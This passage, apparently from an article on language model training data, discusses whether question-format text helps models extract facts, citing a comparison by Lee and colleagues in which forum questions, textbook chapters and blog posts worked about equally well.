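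These comparisons use overall benchmark scores, and the training texts differ in more than the presence of questions. They don't show whether questions about some documents make the facts in other documents easier to extract, as happened in the biography experiments. Lee and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing their forum questions, textbook chapters and blog posts separately, using equal numbers of tokens. All three worked about equally well. For a model that has already learned from a lot of varied text, the question format may have no special advantage over other ways of restating the same material.
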